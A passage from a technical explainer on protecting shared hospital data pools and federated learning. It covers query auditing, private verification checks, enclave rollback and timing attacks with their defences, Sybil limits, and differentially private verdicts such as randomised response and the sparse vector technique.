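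In a related test, the signal faded quickly as the group grew. One participant reversed its updates to damage the model, while the others trained honestly on correct labels. The saboteur scored 23 to 27 points below the honest average in a group of five, but only 1.4 to 5.0 points below it in a group of 100. A free-rider who sent empty updates was even harder to spot, scoring above the honest average in two of the four tests with 100 participants.

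The design of the experiments suggests why larger groups are harder to rank:

| Participants | Chosen per round | Average rounds per participant | Difference in random labels between neighbours in the true ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 40 | 25 percentage points |
| 25 | 5 | 20 | 4.2 points |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 1.0 point |

Each participant in the largest group took part in a quarter as many rounds as those in the smallest, and shared each result with nine others instead of one. The ranking also had to separate participants whose data were almost equally good. More rounds would help with the first problem, so a patient observer could learn more than the results after 100 rounds show. But random labels are a crude stand-in for poor data, and real hospitals' records would differ in many other ways.

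*Detect & Score* (2025) describes quality inference as too inaccurate to catch misbehaviour and combines it with group testing, which examines the updates of selected groups. This reduces privacy somewhat, because each update is then hidden among fewer others.

Quality inference needs different participants in different rounds. Pejó and colleagues therefore suggest having everyone take part every time, though this requires more communication. They also suggest hiding who took part, or restricting who sees each new model. *Beyond Leave-One-Out* (Jaramillo Velez, Biczok and colleagues, 2026) points out that the method doesn't directly apply when a fixed group of organisations all train in every round. Four hospitals could easily do this, and an enclave could keep the intermediate models to itself. But if the hospitals upload at different times and the enclave publishes the model's accuracy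 after each upload, the change in accuracy shows how useful the latest upload was without any need for the three rules.

Full participation doesn't prevent every subtraction either. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues note that a participant who sees the joint model can remove its own update and test what remains, which they use to calculate fair contribution scores. With two hospitals, what remains is the other hospital's update. With four, it is the combined update of the other three, so each hospital's update stays hidden unless the others collude. They assume that participants don't.

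### When a refusal gives the answer away

To prevent such subtractions, the pool could use query auditing, which means checking every request for a statistic and refusing any that would expose one hospital when combined with earlier answers. *Denials leak information* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2013) addresses a flaw in this method: the refusals can themselves reveal private data.

*Query Auditing*, a set of lecture slides by Shmatikov, presents an example by Nissim that fits the hospitals well. Hospital D asks how many records the filter has rejected from hospitals A, B and C in total, and the answer is 15. It then asks for the largest of the three counts.

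Suppose the counts are 2, 4 and 9. The answer would be 9, but hospital D couldn't tell which hospital had nine rejections, so the pool can safely reply. The same is true whenever the counts aren't all equal, because swapping the hospitals around would give the same two answers. But if each hospital has five rejections, the answer would be 5, and three numbers no larger than 5 can add up to 15 only if they are all 5. The pool refuses only in this case, so hospital D can conclude from the refusal that every count is 5, which is what the pool was trying to hide.

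A refusal can also reveal data when combined with a later answer. In Shmatikov's other example, every value lies between 0 and 100, like a rejection rate in percent. Suppose the pool refuses any answer that would narrow a hospital's rate to a range one point wide. Hospital D asks for the sum of A's and B's rates, and the pool refuses. Both rates must therefore be between 0 and 1 or both between 99 and 100, since any other sum would leave a wider range. Hospital D next asks for the sum of B's and C's rates, and the pool answers 50 without taking its earlier refusal into account. B's rate can't be 99 or more, so A's and B's must both be between 0 and 1, and C's must be between 49 and 50. Hospital D now knows all three rates to within a point, although the pool answered only one question.

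In the Stanford thesis *Models and Algorithms for Data Privacy*, Kenthapadi writes that earlier researchers had overlooked this problem, and that an attacker could use some of their auditing methods to compromise the privacy of a large fraction of the people in a database.

### Deciding without the hidden answer

Kenthapadi and colleagues' remedy is simulatable auditing. The pool must decide whether to refuse using only what the asker already knows:

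decision = f(earlier questions, earlier answers, new question)

The hidden data affect this decision only through answers the asker already has. The asker could run f themselves and predict every refusal, so they learn nothing new when one occurs.

In the first example, the pool has already given out a total of 15. It checks every set of counts that adds up to 15 and finds one, 5, 5 and 5, for which giving the largest count would reveal all three. It therefore refuses the question whatever the real counts are, so Hospital D would get the same refusal if they were 2, 4 and 9.

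This protection also blocks useful answers. There are 136 ways to divide 15 rejections among three hospitals, and the strict rule blocks the second answer in all of them, although it would be revealing in only one.

Refusing every question that could have a revealing answer can be even more restrictive for accept-or-reject verdicts. A pool that followed this rule without looking at the data would have to refuse every question about how many records in a group failed, because the answer could be zero, which would reveal that they all passed. Shmatikov gives this difficulty as a reason to look at the actual data when deciding whether to answer, but doing so brings back the leak through refusals. Kenthapadi's thesis also develops a probabilistic definition of a privacy breach to overcome limitations of the older one.

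*Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* instead describes a system that works out everything each refusal reveals and uses this to decide whether to answer later questions. In the rejection-rate example, such a system would detect that the first refusal had left only two possible ranges for hospital B, and could refuse the second question too.

The hospitals can apply the same principle when they decide what to leave out of a report. If they withhold the rejection rate whenever fewer than ten records have failed, a missing rate reveals that fewer than ten failed. They could instead withhold it until at least three hospitals have uploaded since the last report, which reveals nothing new if everyone can already see who has uploaded. This second rule still needs care, because someone could combine overlapping totals, as in the example where three pairs of hospitals were enough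 to work out each one's contribution.

Withholding reasons can cause the same problem. If the filter explains every formatting error but rejects duplicates without comment, a contributor whose record is rejected without explanation knows it was a duplicate. A Vana pool that left out the uniqueness score only when it was low would reveal that somebody had submitted a similar file.

### Checks that a contributor can predict

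Self-contained checks, such as a published range or a file size limit, follow the same principle because the contributor can predict the verdict, but duplicate and outlier checks against the pool do not follow it.

Prio's checks are self-contained because of how it calculates totals from private values, such as the speeds of many cars, without showing any server an individual value. Each car splits its speed into random shares, one for each server. With two servers and arithmetic that wraps around at 1,009, a speed of 87 could become 412 and 684, which add up to 1,096, or 87 after subtracting 1,009. Neither share alone reveals anything about the speed. Each server adds up its shares from all the cars, and the servers combine only these totals.

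The servers also need to reject impossible values, because a single car that reported 100,000 km/h could ruin the average. Each car sends shares of the binary digits of its speed, along with a proof that the digits are valid. For each digit b, the proof must show that b(b − 1) = 0, which is true only for 0 and 1. It must also show that the digits make up the reported speed. With eight digits, no value above 255 can pass. Enforcing a lower maximum, such as 200, requires a further condition. The servers check the proof using their shares and learn only whether the value is valid. The speeds stay private as long as at least one server is honest, but the servers can reliably reject bad values only if all of them are honest.

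To construct the proof, the car has to apply the rule to its own speed. It therefore computes the verdict before it submits anything, and the verdict can't depend on another car's data. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh also describe a version with secret rules, intended for jobs such as detecting spam. The car can't construct the proof in that version, so the servers run the check. If they returned the verdict to the car, it could leak information in the same ways as the hospital filter's.

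A predictable verdict is safe to send to the contributor, but it may not be safe to publish. If 14 of hospital A's 50 records fail a range check, hospital A learns nothing about the other hospitals from that result. But the other hospitals can learn about hospital A by subtracting one published rejection rate from the next.

Gu, Li and Xiong (2021), in *PRECAD*, avoid this leak too, with a check that honest participants always pass. PRECAD is a federated learning system in which two servers check that each model update is no longer than a public limit C. Length here means the square root of the sum of the squared numbers in the update. An honest participant shrinks any update that is too long before sending it. If C is 5, for example, the update (6, 8), which has a length of 10, becomes (3, 4). Each server receives one random share of the result, and together they test whether

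‖x‖² ≤ C²

without seeing the update x. The verdict for an honest participant is always "valid", whether or not it had to shrink its update, so even someone who sees every verdict learns nothing about its data. To prevent tiny rounding errors from causing false rejections, the servers use a limit very slightly above C.

The limit stops a simple attack in which a participant tries to replace the joint model with a harmful one. To outweigh everyone else, the attacker has to send an update much larger than normal, which the servers reject. The servers also add noise to the combined update for privacy, which makes it harder for an attacker to control the result precisely. PRECAD limits the effect of a malicious update, but it does not check whether an update within the limit is malicious.

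### Poison that looks normal on its own

Self-contained checks can't detect a lie within the permitted range. Suppose 100 cars are travelling at an average of 60 km/h. Without a check, one car that reported 100,000 km/h would raise the average to about 1,059. Prio's range check rejects that report, but it accepts false reports of 200 km/h, and five of those would raise the average to 67.

Much poisoned data looks suspicious only when compared with other data. A chest scan labelled "healthy" may have the right format, size and brightness, and look wrong only because three other hospitals have labelled very similar scans "pneumonia". Likewise, ten Sybil identities could each send PRECAD an update of length C in the same direction. Every update would pass, but together they would have ten times the effect of one. A defence like FoolsGold could detect the similarity, but it would again leak information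 about who is taking part.

For some checks, the hospitals could have a filter compare each scan with a published collection, released with the patients' consent, instead of with the pool. Contributors could run these checks themselves, so the verdicts would reveal nothing about other hospitals' patients. The filter would also catch the mislabelled scan if the public collection contained enough similar cases of pneumonia. But a poisoner could test scans against the same collection before submitting them, and no public collection can show that two contributors have submitted scans of the same patient.

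## Submission and privacy budgets kept by an enclave

A limit on submissions or on total ε works only if something counts the verdicts already given. An enclave can keep that count in its protected memory, but it loses the count whenever it crashes or the operator restarts it. To resume counting after a restart, it has to save the count on a disk that the operator controls. This is a risk if the operator is curious about the patients, or if someone at hospital D has bribed an employee of the cloud provider.

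### Restoring an old count

The enclave seals its state before saving it, which means encrypting it and adding a cryptographic tag. The operator can't read the count, and if they change it, the tag no longer matches. But an old copy of the state also has a valid tag, and nothing in it shows that a newer copy exists.

Suppose the filter allows each contributor five submissions. The operator copies the saved state at the start and later puts the copy back:

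| Step | Count in the enclave | Verdicts hospital D has |
|---|---|---|
| Operator copies the saved state | 0 | 0 |
| Hospital D submits five batches | 5 | 5 |
| Operator stops the enclave and restarts it from the copy | 0 | 5 |
| Hospital D submits five more batches | 5 | 10 |

This is a rollback attack, and the ten verdicts are enough for the threshold search in the hospital example. In a fork attack, the operator instead starts two enclaves from the same saved state and sends five batches to each. Each enclave correctly counts its own verdicts but doesn't include the other's.

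If the saved state includes the pool, a rollback also removes the attacker's latest additions. Accepted test batches then leave no trace for investigators, and the filter returns to its earlier rule, so it can't drift during the search.

The enclave could avoid all this by never saving its state, but then an ordinary crash would end the project or force it to start again. Takagi and Hasegawa (2025), in *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting*, point out that honest participants can't tell a real crash from a fake one. An operator could falsely report a crash, ask everyone to start again, and secretly keep the old enclave running with accomplices.

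### Averaging away the noise

In *Elephants Do Not Forget*, Jin, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) carried out a rollback attack on a privacy budget. Of the nine earlier systems they reviewed for answering questions with differential privacy, only one saved its budget to disk, and it had no protection against an operator who restored an old copy. To test the attack, they built a system that ran inside an Intel SGX enclave and kept its budget in an encrypted, authenticated file.

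The enclave held 1,000 census records and had a total budget of ε = 10. The attacker asked how many people had a certain age or income, and the enclave added noise to each count. At ε = 0.5 per answer, the budget should have allowed only 20 answers. Whenever it ran out, the attacker stopped the enclave with the operating system's ordinary "kill" command, started a new one and gave it the original budget file. This let the attacker ask each question up to ten times and average the replies.

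Each reply contains fresh noise, so averaging gradually cancels it. If the noise in one reply has variance σ², the average of k replies has variance

σ²/k.

For the income questions at ε = 0.5, the squared error of a single reply was about 0.25 relative to the squared true counts. By this formula, ten replies should reduce it to about 0.025.

Restoring the enclave's old state also lets an operator remove most of the noise from verdicts. At ε = 0.5, even the most accurate noisy duplicate check is wrong 38% of the time, but if the operator restores the state after each verdict and collects 101 verdicts on the same record, the majority answer will be wrong less than 1% of the time.

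### Recording the answer before releasing it

To prevent this, Jin and colleagues designed ElephantDP, which relies on a separate service to record which saved state is the newest. Such a state-continuity service needs to store very little: a counter and a hash of the latest state. It accepts a new hash only if the accompanying number is exactly one higher than its counter. ElephantDP answers a question in this order:

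1. The enclave computes the noisy answer and the remaining budget.
2. It saves the question, the answer, the budget and the next counter number to disk, in encrypted form.
3. It sends the hash of this saved state to the service.
4. If the service accepts the hash, the enclave releases the answer. Otherwise it shuts down.

If the enclave released the answer before step 3, the operator could stop it at that moment and keep an answer that the service had never recorded. ElephantDP saves the answer along with the budget because an enclave that crashed after step 3 would have spent the budget without replying. If it then recomputed the answer, it would draw new noise, and an operator who had already received the first reply could average the two. ElephantDP prevents this by resending the stored answer.

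The enclave saves its state to disk before it registers the hash with the service. In the reverse order, a crash between the two steps would leave the service with the hash of a state that no longer exists, and no enclave could restart. With ElephantDP's order, the saved state can be one step ahead of the service, and a restarted enclave updates the service before it replies to anyone. The registration step also prevents forks. If two enclaves both start from state 7, only one can register state 8, and the other has to shut down.

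ElephantDP assumes a dataset that never changes, but the hospitals' pool grows with each accepted batch. Their filter would also have to save each accepted batch, or a hash of the whole pool, in the same state as the count. Otherwise an operator could combine the current count with an old pool.

Across six kinds of question, ElephantDP took 1.1 to 3.2 times as long as a system with no enclave, encryption or rollback protection. Computing a correlation between age and income took 29.1 milliseconds instead of 27.6, and a table of average incomes by age took 18.2 instead of 5.7. Smaller versions of that table had a relative overhead of up to 3.9 times. Updating the service took 1.4 milliseconds with three machines and 3.1 with seven, all in one data centre. Machines at four separate hospitals would be slower, but a contributor waiting for a verdict on a batch would hardly notice the extra delay.

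### Timing a verdict that never arrives

Kirschte, Peinemann and colleagues (2026) object in *MammothDP* that ElephantDP limits how many answers leave the enclave but not how many the enclave computes. An operator can request a computation, measure how long it takes, and stop the enclave before it saves anything. The budget on disk is unchanged and the service has recorded nothing, so the operator can repeat this with any question as often as they like.

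A training program's running time can reveal whether a record was in the training data. Researchers timed a program that trains a model made of decision trees with differential privacy at ε = 0.1, running it 500 times with a particular record and 500 times without it. By guessing that every run longer than 2.64 seconds included the record, they identified 29% of the runs that did and wrongly flagged 0.2% of the others. At that false-positive rate, an attacker who saw only the finished model could identify at most about 0.22% of the runs that included the record, so the detection rate from timing was roughly 130 times the limit that the privacy guarantee seemed to set.

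The test exaggerates the danger to a large pool. Each run used only about three records and built 30,000 trees, so one more record added a lot of work. The false-positive rate of 0.2% is one run out of 500. In a pool of 10,000 records, one record would change the running time far less. However, an operator who can repeat the computation without limit can average out much of the random variation. Jin and colleagues had excluded such attacks from their security claims and warned that an interrupted computation could leak information if its running time or output length depended on the data.

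MammothDP reverses the order. The enclave registers each input with the state-continuity service before it starts computing:

new tag = hash(old tag, input)

Once the service has stored the new tag, the old saved state no longer matches it. If the enclave crashes during the computation, it can restart only with the same input, because no other input produces the stored tag. The random numbers come from a seed that the data owners create together at the start, so a second run adds exactly the same noise, and averaging the results can't reduce it.

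Fixing the noise would not be enough if the operator could change the input, as Eichner, Ramage and colleagues (2024) explain in *Confidential Federated Computations*. Suppose the true total is 100 and the noise is 3, so the enclave releases 103. If the operator leaves out hospital A and repeats the calculation with the same noise, the result might be 96. Subtracting 96 from 103 cancels the noise and gives hospital A's exact contribution, 7.

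The operator can still time repeated runs on the same input, so Kirschte and colleagues also rewrote the program to do the same work whatever the records contain. It reads every record in a fixed order and follows every branch of every tree, then discards the results it doesn't need. The number of records still affects the running time, and padding to a fixed size fails if the real dataset is larger. Each data owner therefore adds a random number of dummy records. With settings that add only 0.001 to ε, this comes to about 10,000 dummies on average.

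Protection against timing leaks added the most running time. The rewritten program took between 1.6 and 69.4 times as long as the original, while rollback protection added about five seconds to each training run. That delay would be reasonable for a batch of hospital records but not for a filter that returns a separate verdict on each of 10,000 records.

### What the waiting time gives away

The time the filter takes to reach a verdict also leaks information, and the contributor can measure it without the operator's help. Suppose the filter checks date formats in a millisecond, looks for duplicates in a second, and then spends ten minutes testing whether the batch improves the model. If it stops at the first failure, a bare "reject" after one second means the batch contained a duplicate, so the contributor learns the reason even if the hospitals have decided to withhold it. A duplicate search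 through the whole pool also takes longer as the pool grows, so its running time can reveal how much other hospitals have uploaded.

The filter could run every check on every batch and release all its verdicts at a fixed hour, such as midnight. This would hide the running time from contributors if the work always finished by then. The operator could still observe when the processor is busy, which parts of memory the program uses and, with some attacks, each instruction it executes. Hiding the computation from the operator requires the kind of rewriting that MammothDP needed.

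### Where to keep the counter

ElephantDP and MammothDP both depend on a service that the operator can't roll back. One option is a security chip called a trusted platform module (TPM), which has a small permanent memory. MammothDP can use one because it only needs to read and write a value, whereas ElephantDP needs a service that checks the counter. But a single chip can fail, and Takagi and Hasegawa warn of a "cuckoo attack", in which the operator secretly connects the enclave to a different chip that the attacker controls. The enclave can't reliably check that the chip is in the same machine.

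The alternative is for a group of enclaves on different machines to keep copies of the counter. ElephantDP's service was adapted from one such system, Narrator. Takagi and Hasegawa say that Narrator's protection fails if an attacker can roll back most of the machines. Other systems, such as Nimble, avoid this by relying on the machines that are still running, but they can't recover if most of the machines crash at once. The four hospitals could each host one machine, so that no single operator controlled a majority.

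Eichner and colleagues at Google built a system that prevents an operator from getting around usage limits by erasing an enclave's memory. Phones upload encrypted data, and each upload comes with a policy that states which programs may use it and how many times. An enclave called the ledger keeps the decryption keys and the usage counts in the same memory. If the operator restarts the ledger to erase the counts, the keys are lost too and nobody can read the data.

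In the hospitals' pool, hospital A could attach a rule to its records that lets the filter consult them for at most 100 verdicts. After a crash, though, hospital A would have to upload the records again, and the new ledger would start from zero. Google's phones keep their own log of what they have contributed, which can stop them from sending the same data twice within a set period. The hospitals would need a similar record outside the enclave.

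Because machines crash, Google also copies the ledger's state across several enclaves. A public log lists the approved programs and policies, so outsiders can check what could happen to any upload. Eichner and colleagues still assume the enclave hardware works as promised. Their first version doesn't defend against physical tampering, processor flaws, or timing and other side channels.

### Leaving out one hospital

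An operator can also influence verdicts by deciding which uploads reach the enclave. In *DIST-FL*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) combined this with rollback to expose individual updates in federated learning. The operator lets the enclave average everyone's updates, restores its earlier state, then blocks hospital A's update and gets a second average without it. The operator can then work out hospital A's update by subtraction, as with the published rejection rates.

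The attack also works on Krum, a defence against poisoning that selects the single update closest to the others. If removing hospital A's update changes the result, Krum had selected that update, so the first result is a copy of it. An operator could probe the hospitals' filter in the same way by getting two verdicts on the same batch, one with hospital A's records in the pool and one without them.

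DIST-FL prevents the repetition by recording each step in a ledger built on Nimble. To prevent the operator from dropping messages, it uses 2f + 1 servers, of which at most f may be dishonest. The server in charge must collect lists of received updates from f + 1 servers, counting itself, and include any updates it missed. With three servers, at most one of them dishonest, any two lists include at least one from an honest server.

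Wu and colleagues say that Google's ledger prevents repeated aggregation but lets the operator choose whose data go in. This could bias a model, but it is less of a threat to privacy in Google's system because the enclave adds enough noise to hide any one participant, whoever else takes part. DIST-FL assumes its servers have no side-channel leaks and that somebody has already checked the participants' identities.

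### Five verdicts for each account

Even if nobody can roll back an enclave's count of submissions, one person can get around the limit by opening more accounts. If each account gets five verdicts, someone with 30 Sybil identities gets 150, much as one team used at least 30 accounts to evade ImageNet's limit. An enclave can verify that a submission carries a valid signature from a registered key, but it can't detect whether the same person holds 29 other keys. The limit therefore depends on how well someone checked identities before registering the keys. Four hospitals can agree on such a check in a contract, but a public pool that accepts any new wallet doesn't have one.

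The hospitals could instead set one privacy budget for the pool and deduct every verdict from it, whoever asks. An attacker then can't use extra accounts to learn more about the patients than the budget allows, but can use them to exhaust the budget and leave honest contributors with no verdicts. The budget also protects only the records in the pool, so if the hospitals chose a secret threshold by hand, an attacker can still use extra accounts to search for it.

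Fake participants can also expose a real one if all the other contributions to a published total are theirs. To prevent this, Eichner and colleagues require a privacy guarantee that holds even if every other participant is fake. The enclave limits the size of each contribution and adds enough noise to hide any single one. Before uploading anything, each phone checks that the approved program does this.

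Takagi and Hasegawa use the participants to detect rollbacks. At each step of training, the enclave picks a random group of them as auditors for the next step. The next enclave has to show the auditors which state it started from, and it can continue only with signatures from well over half of them. An honest auditor signs only once for each state, so two enclaves that start from the same state can't both collect enough signatures unless many of the auditors are corrupt. The enclave picks the auditors because an operator would pick its own Sybil identities.

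If 10% of participants are corrupt and 10% drop out, 129 auditors per step are enough to keep the chance of a successful fork at about one in 100 million over 10,000 steps. This assumes ten million participants, all available to be chosen. Each auditor downloads about five kilobytes and sends back a 64-byte signature.

Random selection would be pointless with four hospitals, but all four could act as auditors and require three signatures for each step. Any two groups of three share at least two hospitals. If only one hospital is corrupt, at least one of those two is honest and will refuse to sign for a second enclave. The filter could also keep working with one hospital offline.

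With millions of participants, the calculation depends on the 10% figure. Takagi and Hasegawa assume that a trusted authority certifies the list of participants and confirms that no more than that share are malicious. In a pool where anyone can open another wallet, no authority could certify this without first finding out who holds each wallet.

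## Submission limits, coarse verdicts and added noise compared

A filter's verdicts can leak its settings, which helps a poisoner, and facts about the pool, which can harm the people in it. Many defences reduce one of these leaks much more than the other. They can also make it harder for an honest hospital to correct a faulty batch it has uploaded. The table compares the main options for the hospital filter.

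| Defence | Effect on a poisoner | Protection for the pool | Cost to an honest hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on verdicts | Fewer tries, unless the attacker has more accounts | Fewer people checked, but one verdict can expose one person | May run out of tries before its data are right |
| Fee per verdict | Long searches cost more | Broad searches cost more, but checking one person stays cheap | Pays for its own mistakes |
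| One bit per batch | Less information per try | Little, because a batch can contain a single record | Can't tell which record failed |
| Delayed verdicts | Slows any search that relies on earlier answers | Little, because the attacker can test many names at once | Waits to make corrections |
| No verdicts | Has to guess, or test the finished model | The model can still reveal members | Never hears about its mistakes |
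| Self-contained checks only | None, because the attacker can run them at home | Complete, for a verdict that only the contributor sees | None, but the pool keeps its duplicates |
| Noisy scores or counts | Little | Hides single records until the privacy budget runs out | Some verdicts are wrong |

### Five tries or a hundred

Suppose a poisoner disguises the same poison in different ways, and each version has an independent 1% chance of passing. The chance that at least one of n versions passes is

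1 − 0.99ⁿ

which is 4.9% for five tries and 63% for 100. A limit of five would usually stop this attacker, but twenty false accounts with five tries each restore the 63%.

The limit is much easier on an honest hospital. If each correction has an even chance of fixing the problem, the hospital will succeed within five tries 97% of the time. But the limit works only while honest batches are much more likely to pass than poisoned ones. An attacker who tests batches on their own copy of the filter, and submits only the most promising, might have a 20% chance with each and would then succeed within five tries 67% of the time.

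Attackers who use each answer to choose their next try also succeed more often than they would with independent tries. Suppose the filter accepts only batches whose average falls within a narrow hidden range, and the attacker has 100 versions, sorted by average, of which one passes. Five random picks find it 5% of the time. If each rejection comes with a reason, "too high" or "too low", the attacker can start in the middle and discard about half the remaining versions after each try. The attacker then finds the passing version within five tries 31% of the time, and always within seven. The PDF attack gained a similar advantage from accept-or-reject verdicts without reasons.

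Assuming the tries are independent can also overstate the attacker's chance of success. If all 100 versions share a feature that the filter always rejects, none will pass.

A submission limit protects the people in the pool less, because a duplicate test needs only one or two verdicts per person. The limit also has to count verdicts instead of uploads, because if the filter gives a separate verdict on every record in a batch of 1,000, an attacker can check 5,000 people with five uploads.

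### Fees, single bits and delays

A fee per submission also costs poisoners more than honest contributors, because their batches are rejected more often. An attacker with a 1% chance of acceptance per try needs 100 tries on average, while a hospital with a 50% chance needs two, so the attacker pays 50 times as much. Refunding the fee for accepted batches would save honest hospitals money, but it would also make membership tests cheaper. Most people the attacker asks about won't be in the pool, so their records will be accepted and the fee refunded.

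An attacker can still search for members when the filter gives only one verdict per batch. If the filter rejects any batch that contains a duplicate, the attacker can submit 1,000 names and learn from a single verdict whether at least one of those people is in the pool. If exactly one is, the attacker can identify that person with ten more verdicts by submitting half of the remaining candidates each time.

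An honest hospital with one accidental duplicate among 1,000 records would need the same search to find it, so a limit of five verdicts would stop the hospital as well as the attacker. The filter could spare the hospital this search by silently dropping duplicates and accepting the rest of the batch. The verdict would then reveal nothing about duplicates, although the trained model might still reveal them.

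Delays mainly hinder poisoners. If verdicts come once a month, the ten-answer threshold search takes ten months. An attacker can cut this to two months by submitting 31 batches at once, spaced evenly across the range, which narrows the threshold to 1/32 of the range. Another 31 the next month narrow it to 1/1,024. This uses 62 verdicts instead of ten, so a delay works best together with a submission limit. Delays hardly affect duplicate tests, because the attacker doesn't need the answer about one person before asking about another.

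The hospitals can make all these restrictions easier to live with by publishing their self-contained checks as a program. Each hospital can then run the program on its own machines, as often as it likes, to find wrong date formats and impossible values. These checks need no limit because, as with simulatable auditing, the hospital could have predicted the answers. It can save its few enclave verdicts for problems that the program can't detect.

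### Flipping the verdict

To hide whether a particular record is in the pool, the filter can deliberately give some wrong answers. This method is called randomised response. Wang, in *Lecture 3 Sparse vector technique and linear query release*, gives the rule for a yes-or-no answer: keep the true answer with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε), and otherwise flip it. The probability of a flip is therefore

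1/(1 + e^ε)

or 27% at ε = 1 and 48% at ε = 0.1, where the answer is little better than a coin toss.

At ε = 1, the filter reports a duplicate for 73% of records that are in the pool and 27% of those that aren't. The first probability is e times the second, the largest ratio that differential privacy allows at this ε. No other way of flipping verdicts could bring the error rate below 27% while keeping it equal in both cases.

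Adding noise can produce more false alarms than correct reports of duplicates. If 5% of a hospital's records are duplicates, the filter reports 29% as duplicates at ε = 1, and only one in eight of those reports is right. If the filter also acts on the noisy verdicts, it discards 27% of the new records and keeps 27% of the duplicates. If it instead acted on the true answers and randomly flipped only the verdicts it sends the hospital, the pool would be cleaner, but the hospital still couldn't rely on those verdicts, and the model would still depend on the true answers.

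Each answer also uses up some of the privacy budget, and noise can only postpone the loss of privacy. Dwork and Roth describe a "Fundamental Law of Information Recovery," under which overly accurate answers to too many questions eventually destroy privacy, whatever method protects the data.

### Counting matches in a batch

The filter can give a hospital more reliable information by reporting one noisy total for a batch. Suppose a hospital uploads 1,000 different records, of which 100 are already in the pool. If the filter flips each record's verdict separately at ε = 1, the hospital can correct for the expected number of flips and estimate the number of matches with a standard deviation of about 30. If the enclave instead counts the matches and adds Laplace noise with a scale of 1 to the total, the standard deviation is 1.4. By the error bound in Wang's slides, the reported total is within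 three of the true one 95% of the time.

This small amount of noise is enough only if one pool record can change the total by at most 1, which depends on what the enclave counts. An attacker could submit 1,000 copies of a neighbour's record. If the enclave counts submitted records that have a match, the total is 1,000 when the neighbour is in the pool and 0 otherwise, so the sensitivity is as large as the batch.

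The enclave should instead count records in the pool:

c(x; D) = the number of records in D that match at least one record in x

Each pool record now adds either 0 or 1, however many copies the attacker submits. Kaplan, Mansour and Stemmer (2020), in *The Sparse Vector Technique, Revisited*, call this kind of question a counting query.

| What the enclave counts | Total if the neighbour is absent | Total if the neighbour is present | Noise scale at ε = 1 |
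|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted records with a match | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Distinct pool records matched | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Private valuation methods that add noise to a few counts instead of to the scores take a similar approach. With the safer count, the attacker who submits 1,000 copies has to tell 0 from 1 through noise with a scale of 1, and will guess wrong at least 30% of the time.

Near-duplicate removal can break this guarantee. As in the hub-and-spoke attack, one record can cause the filter to remove many others, and so change later counts by more than 1. The enclave can avoid this by counting matches against a list of everything it has received, including records it later dropped. One extra upload then adds at most 1 to a count.

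The hospital can't tell from a noisy total which of its records are duplicates. That matters little if the enclave removes them itself, but the hospital still can't check whether the removals were correct.

### Paying only for high counts

Most honest batches will contain few duplicates. The hospitals mainly need to know when a batch contains many, perhaps because somebody has uploaded last month's file again. The sparse vector technique uses the privacy budget efficiently in this situation. In the basic version that Kaplan and colleagues describe, the enclave would work as follows:

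1. Add Laplace noise with scale 2/ε to the threshold once, and keep the result secret.
2. For each batch, count the matches and add fresh Laplace noise with scale 4/ε.
3. If the noisy count is below the noisy threshold, answer "below" and continue with the next batch.
4. Otherwise, answer "above" and stop.

The total privacy loss is ε, however many times the enclave answers "below". *Understanding the Sparse Vector Technique for Differential Privacy* (Lyu, Su and Li, 2016) explains why. An extra record in the pool raises each count by at most 1. If the secret threshold were also 1 higher, every "below" answer would be at least as likely as before, so a single change to the threshold compensates for the extra record in all of them. Because the threshold is noisy, raising it by 1 changes the probabilities by a factor of at most e^(ε/2). The "above" answer accounts for the other ε/2.

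Lyu and colleagues quote an accuracy bound from Dwork and Roth's book. For k batches and a failure probability of β, the error is at most

α = 8(ln k + ln(2/β))/ε.

With 100 batches, ε = 1 and β = 0.05, this gives α = 66 records. If the threshold is 100 matches, there is a 95% chance that the filter correctly classifies every batch with fewer than 34 matches or more than 166. The bound assumes that only the last batch may be near or above the threshold, since the process stops there. For 10,000 batches, α rises only to 103. Dividing the same budget among 100 separate noisy counts would require noise with a scale of 100 and raise the 95% bound to about 760 records.

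The bound of 66 is also cautious. Calculating the error directly from the two noise scales gives about 41. Lyu and colleagues prove that half the noise on each count is enough if adding a record can never raise some counts while lowering others. Match counts meet this condition, so the error falls to about 24. In *Accuracy-enhanced Sparse Vector Technique with Exponential Noise and Optimal Threshold Correction*, Liu, Wang and colleagues propose a newer version of the technique with a different noise distribution and an adjusted threshold.

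The technique is easy to get wrong. Of five earlier versions that Lyu and colleagues examined, only one met the privacy guarantee claimed for it, and three had no guarantee at any finite ε. One of these three released the noisy count along with the answer "above". The count shows that the secret threshold must be lower, and after that the "below" answers use up privacy budget too. A hospital that wants to know how far over the threshold it was needs a new count with fresh noise, which uses additional privacy budget.

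An attacker can also stop the process for everyone by uploading an accepted batch again, which triggers "above". The enclave could allow several "above" answers, but the noise on each count would grow in proportion to the number allowed. How the enclave divides the budget then matters a great deal. In one test on real data, Lyu and colleagues used the technique to pick the 50 most common items at a total ε of 0.1. With the version from Dwork and Roth's book, the chosen items were on average only about 30% as common as the true top 50, compared with above 95% for Lyu and colleagues' own version.

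Kaplan and colleagues avoid stopping altogether. After an "above" answer, the simplest form of their method stops comparing new batches with the records that contributed to that answer, but continues with the rest. An attacker who uploaded the same batch again would mostly use up their own records. However, for a total ε of 1 and a δ of about 3 × 10⁻⁶, the formula in their proof gives a noise scale of roughly 31,000 records, which is larger than any possible count in a pool of 10,000. The result describes how error grows in very large datasets, and a more careful proof might need less noise.

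A simpler option for four hospitals is for the enclave to run the basic technique separately for each one, with a quarter of the budget per run. A hospital that triggers "above" on purpose then ends only its own run, but the error for each hospital is four times as large.

Delaying verdicts until all the batches have arrived can also help here, because the enclave can then use the exponential mechanism, which picks a batch at random but gives batches with more matches a much higher chance. For finding one batch that clearly stands out among 100, Lyu and colleagues' formula gives an error of 7.5 records, compared with 66 for the sparse vector technique. The exponential mechanism always picks a batch, so it can choose one for closer inspection but can't show whether any batch needs it.

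### One record or a whole hospital

All these calculations assume the noise only has to hide a single record. Suppose hospital A supplied 2,500 of the pool's 10,000 records and wants to hide everything it contributed. The guarantee weakens in proportion to the number of records it has to cover, so keeping the hospital's total ε at 1 requires an ε of 0.0004 for each record. The noise on a match count then has a scale of 2,500 instead of 1, and a batch with 100 duplicates looks much like one with none.

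The enclave could reduce the noise by capping each hospital's effect on the count. If hospital A's records can add at most 20 matches, noise with a scale of 20 is enough to hide the whole hospital. But a batch that copied 1,000 of hospital A's records would count as only 20 matches, so the filter could miss the copying it was meant to detect.

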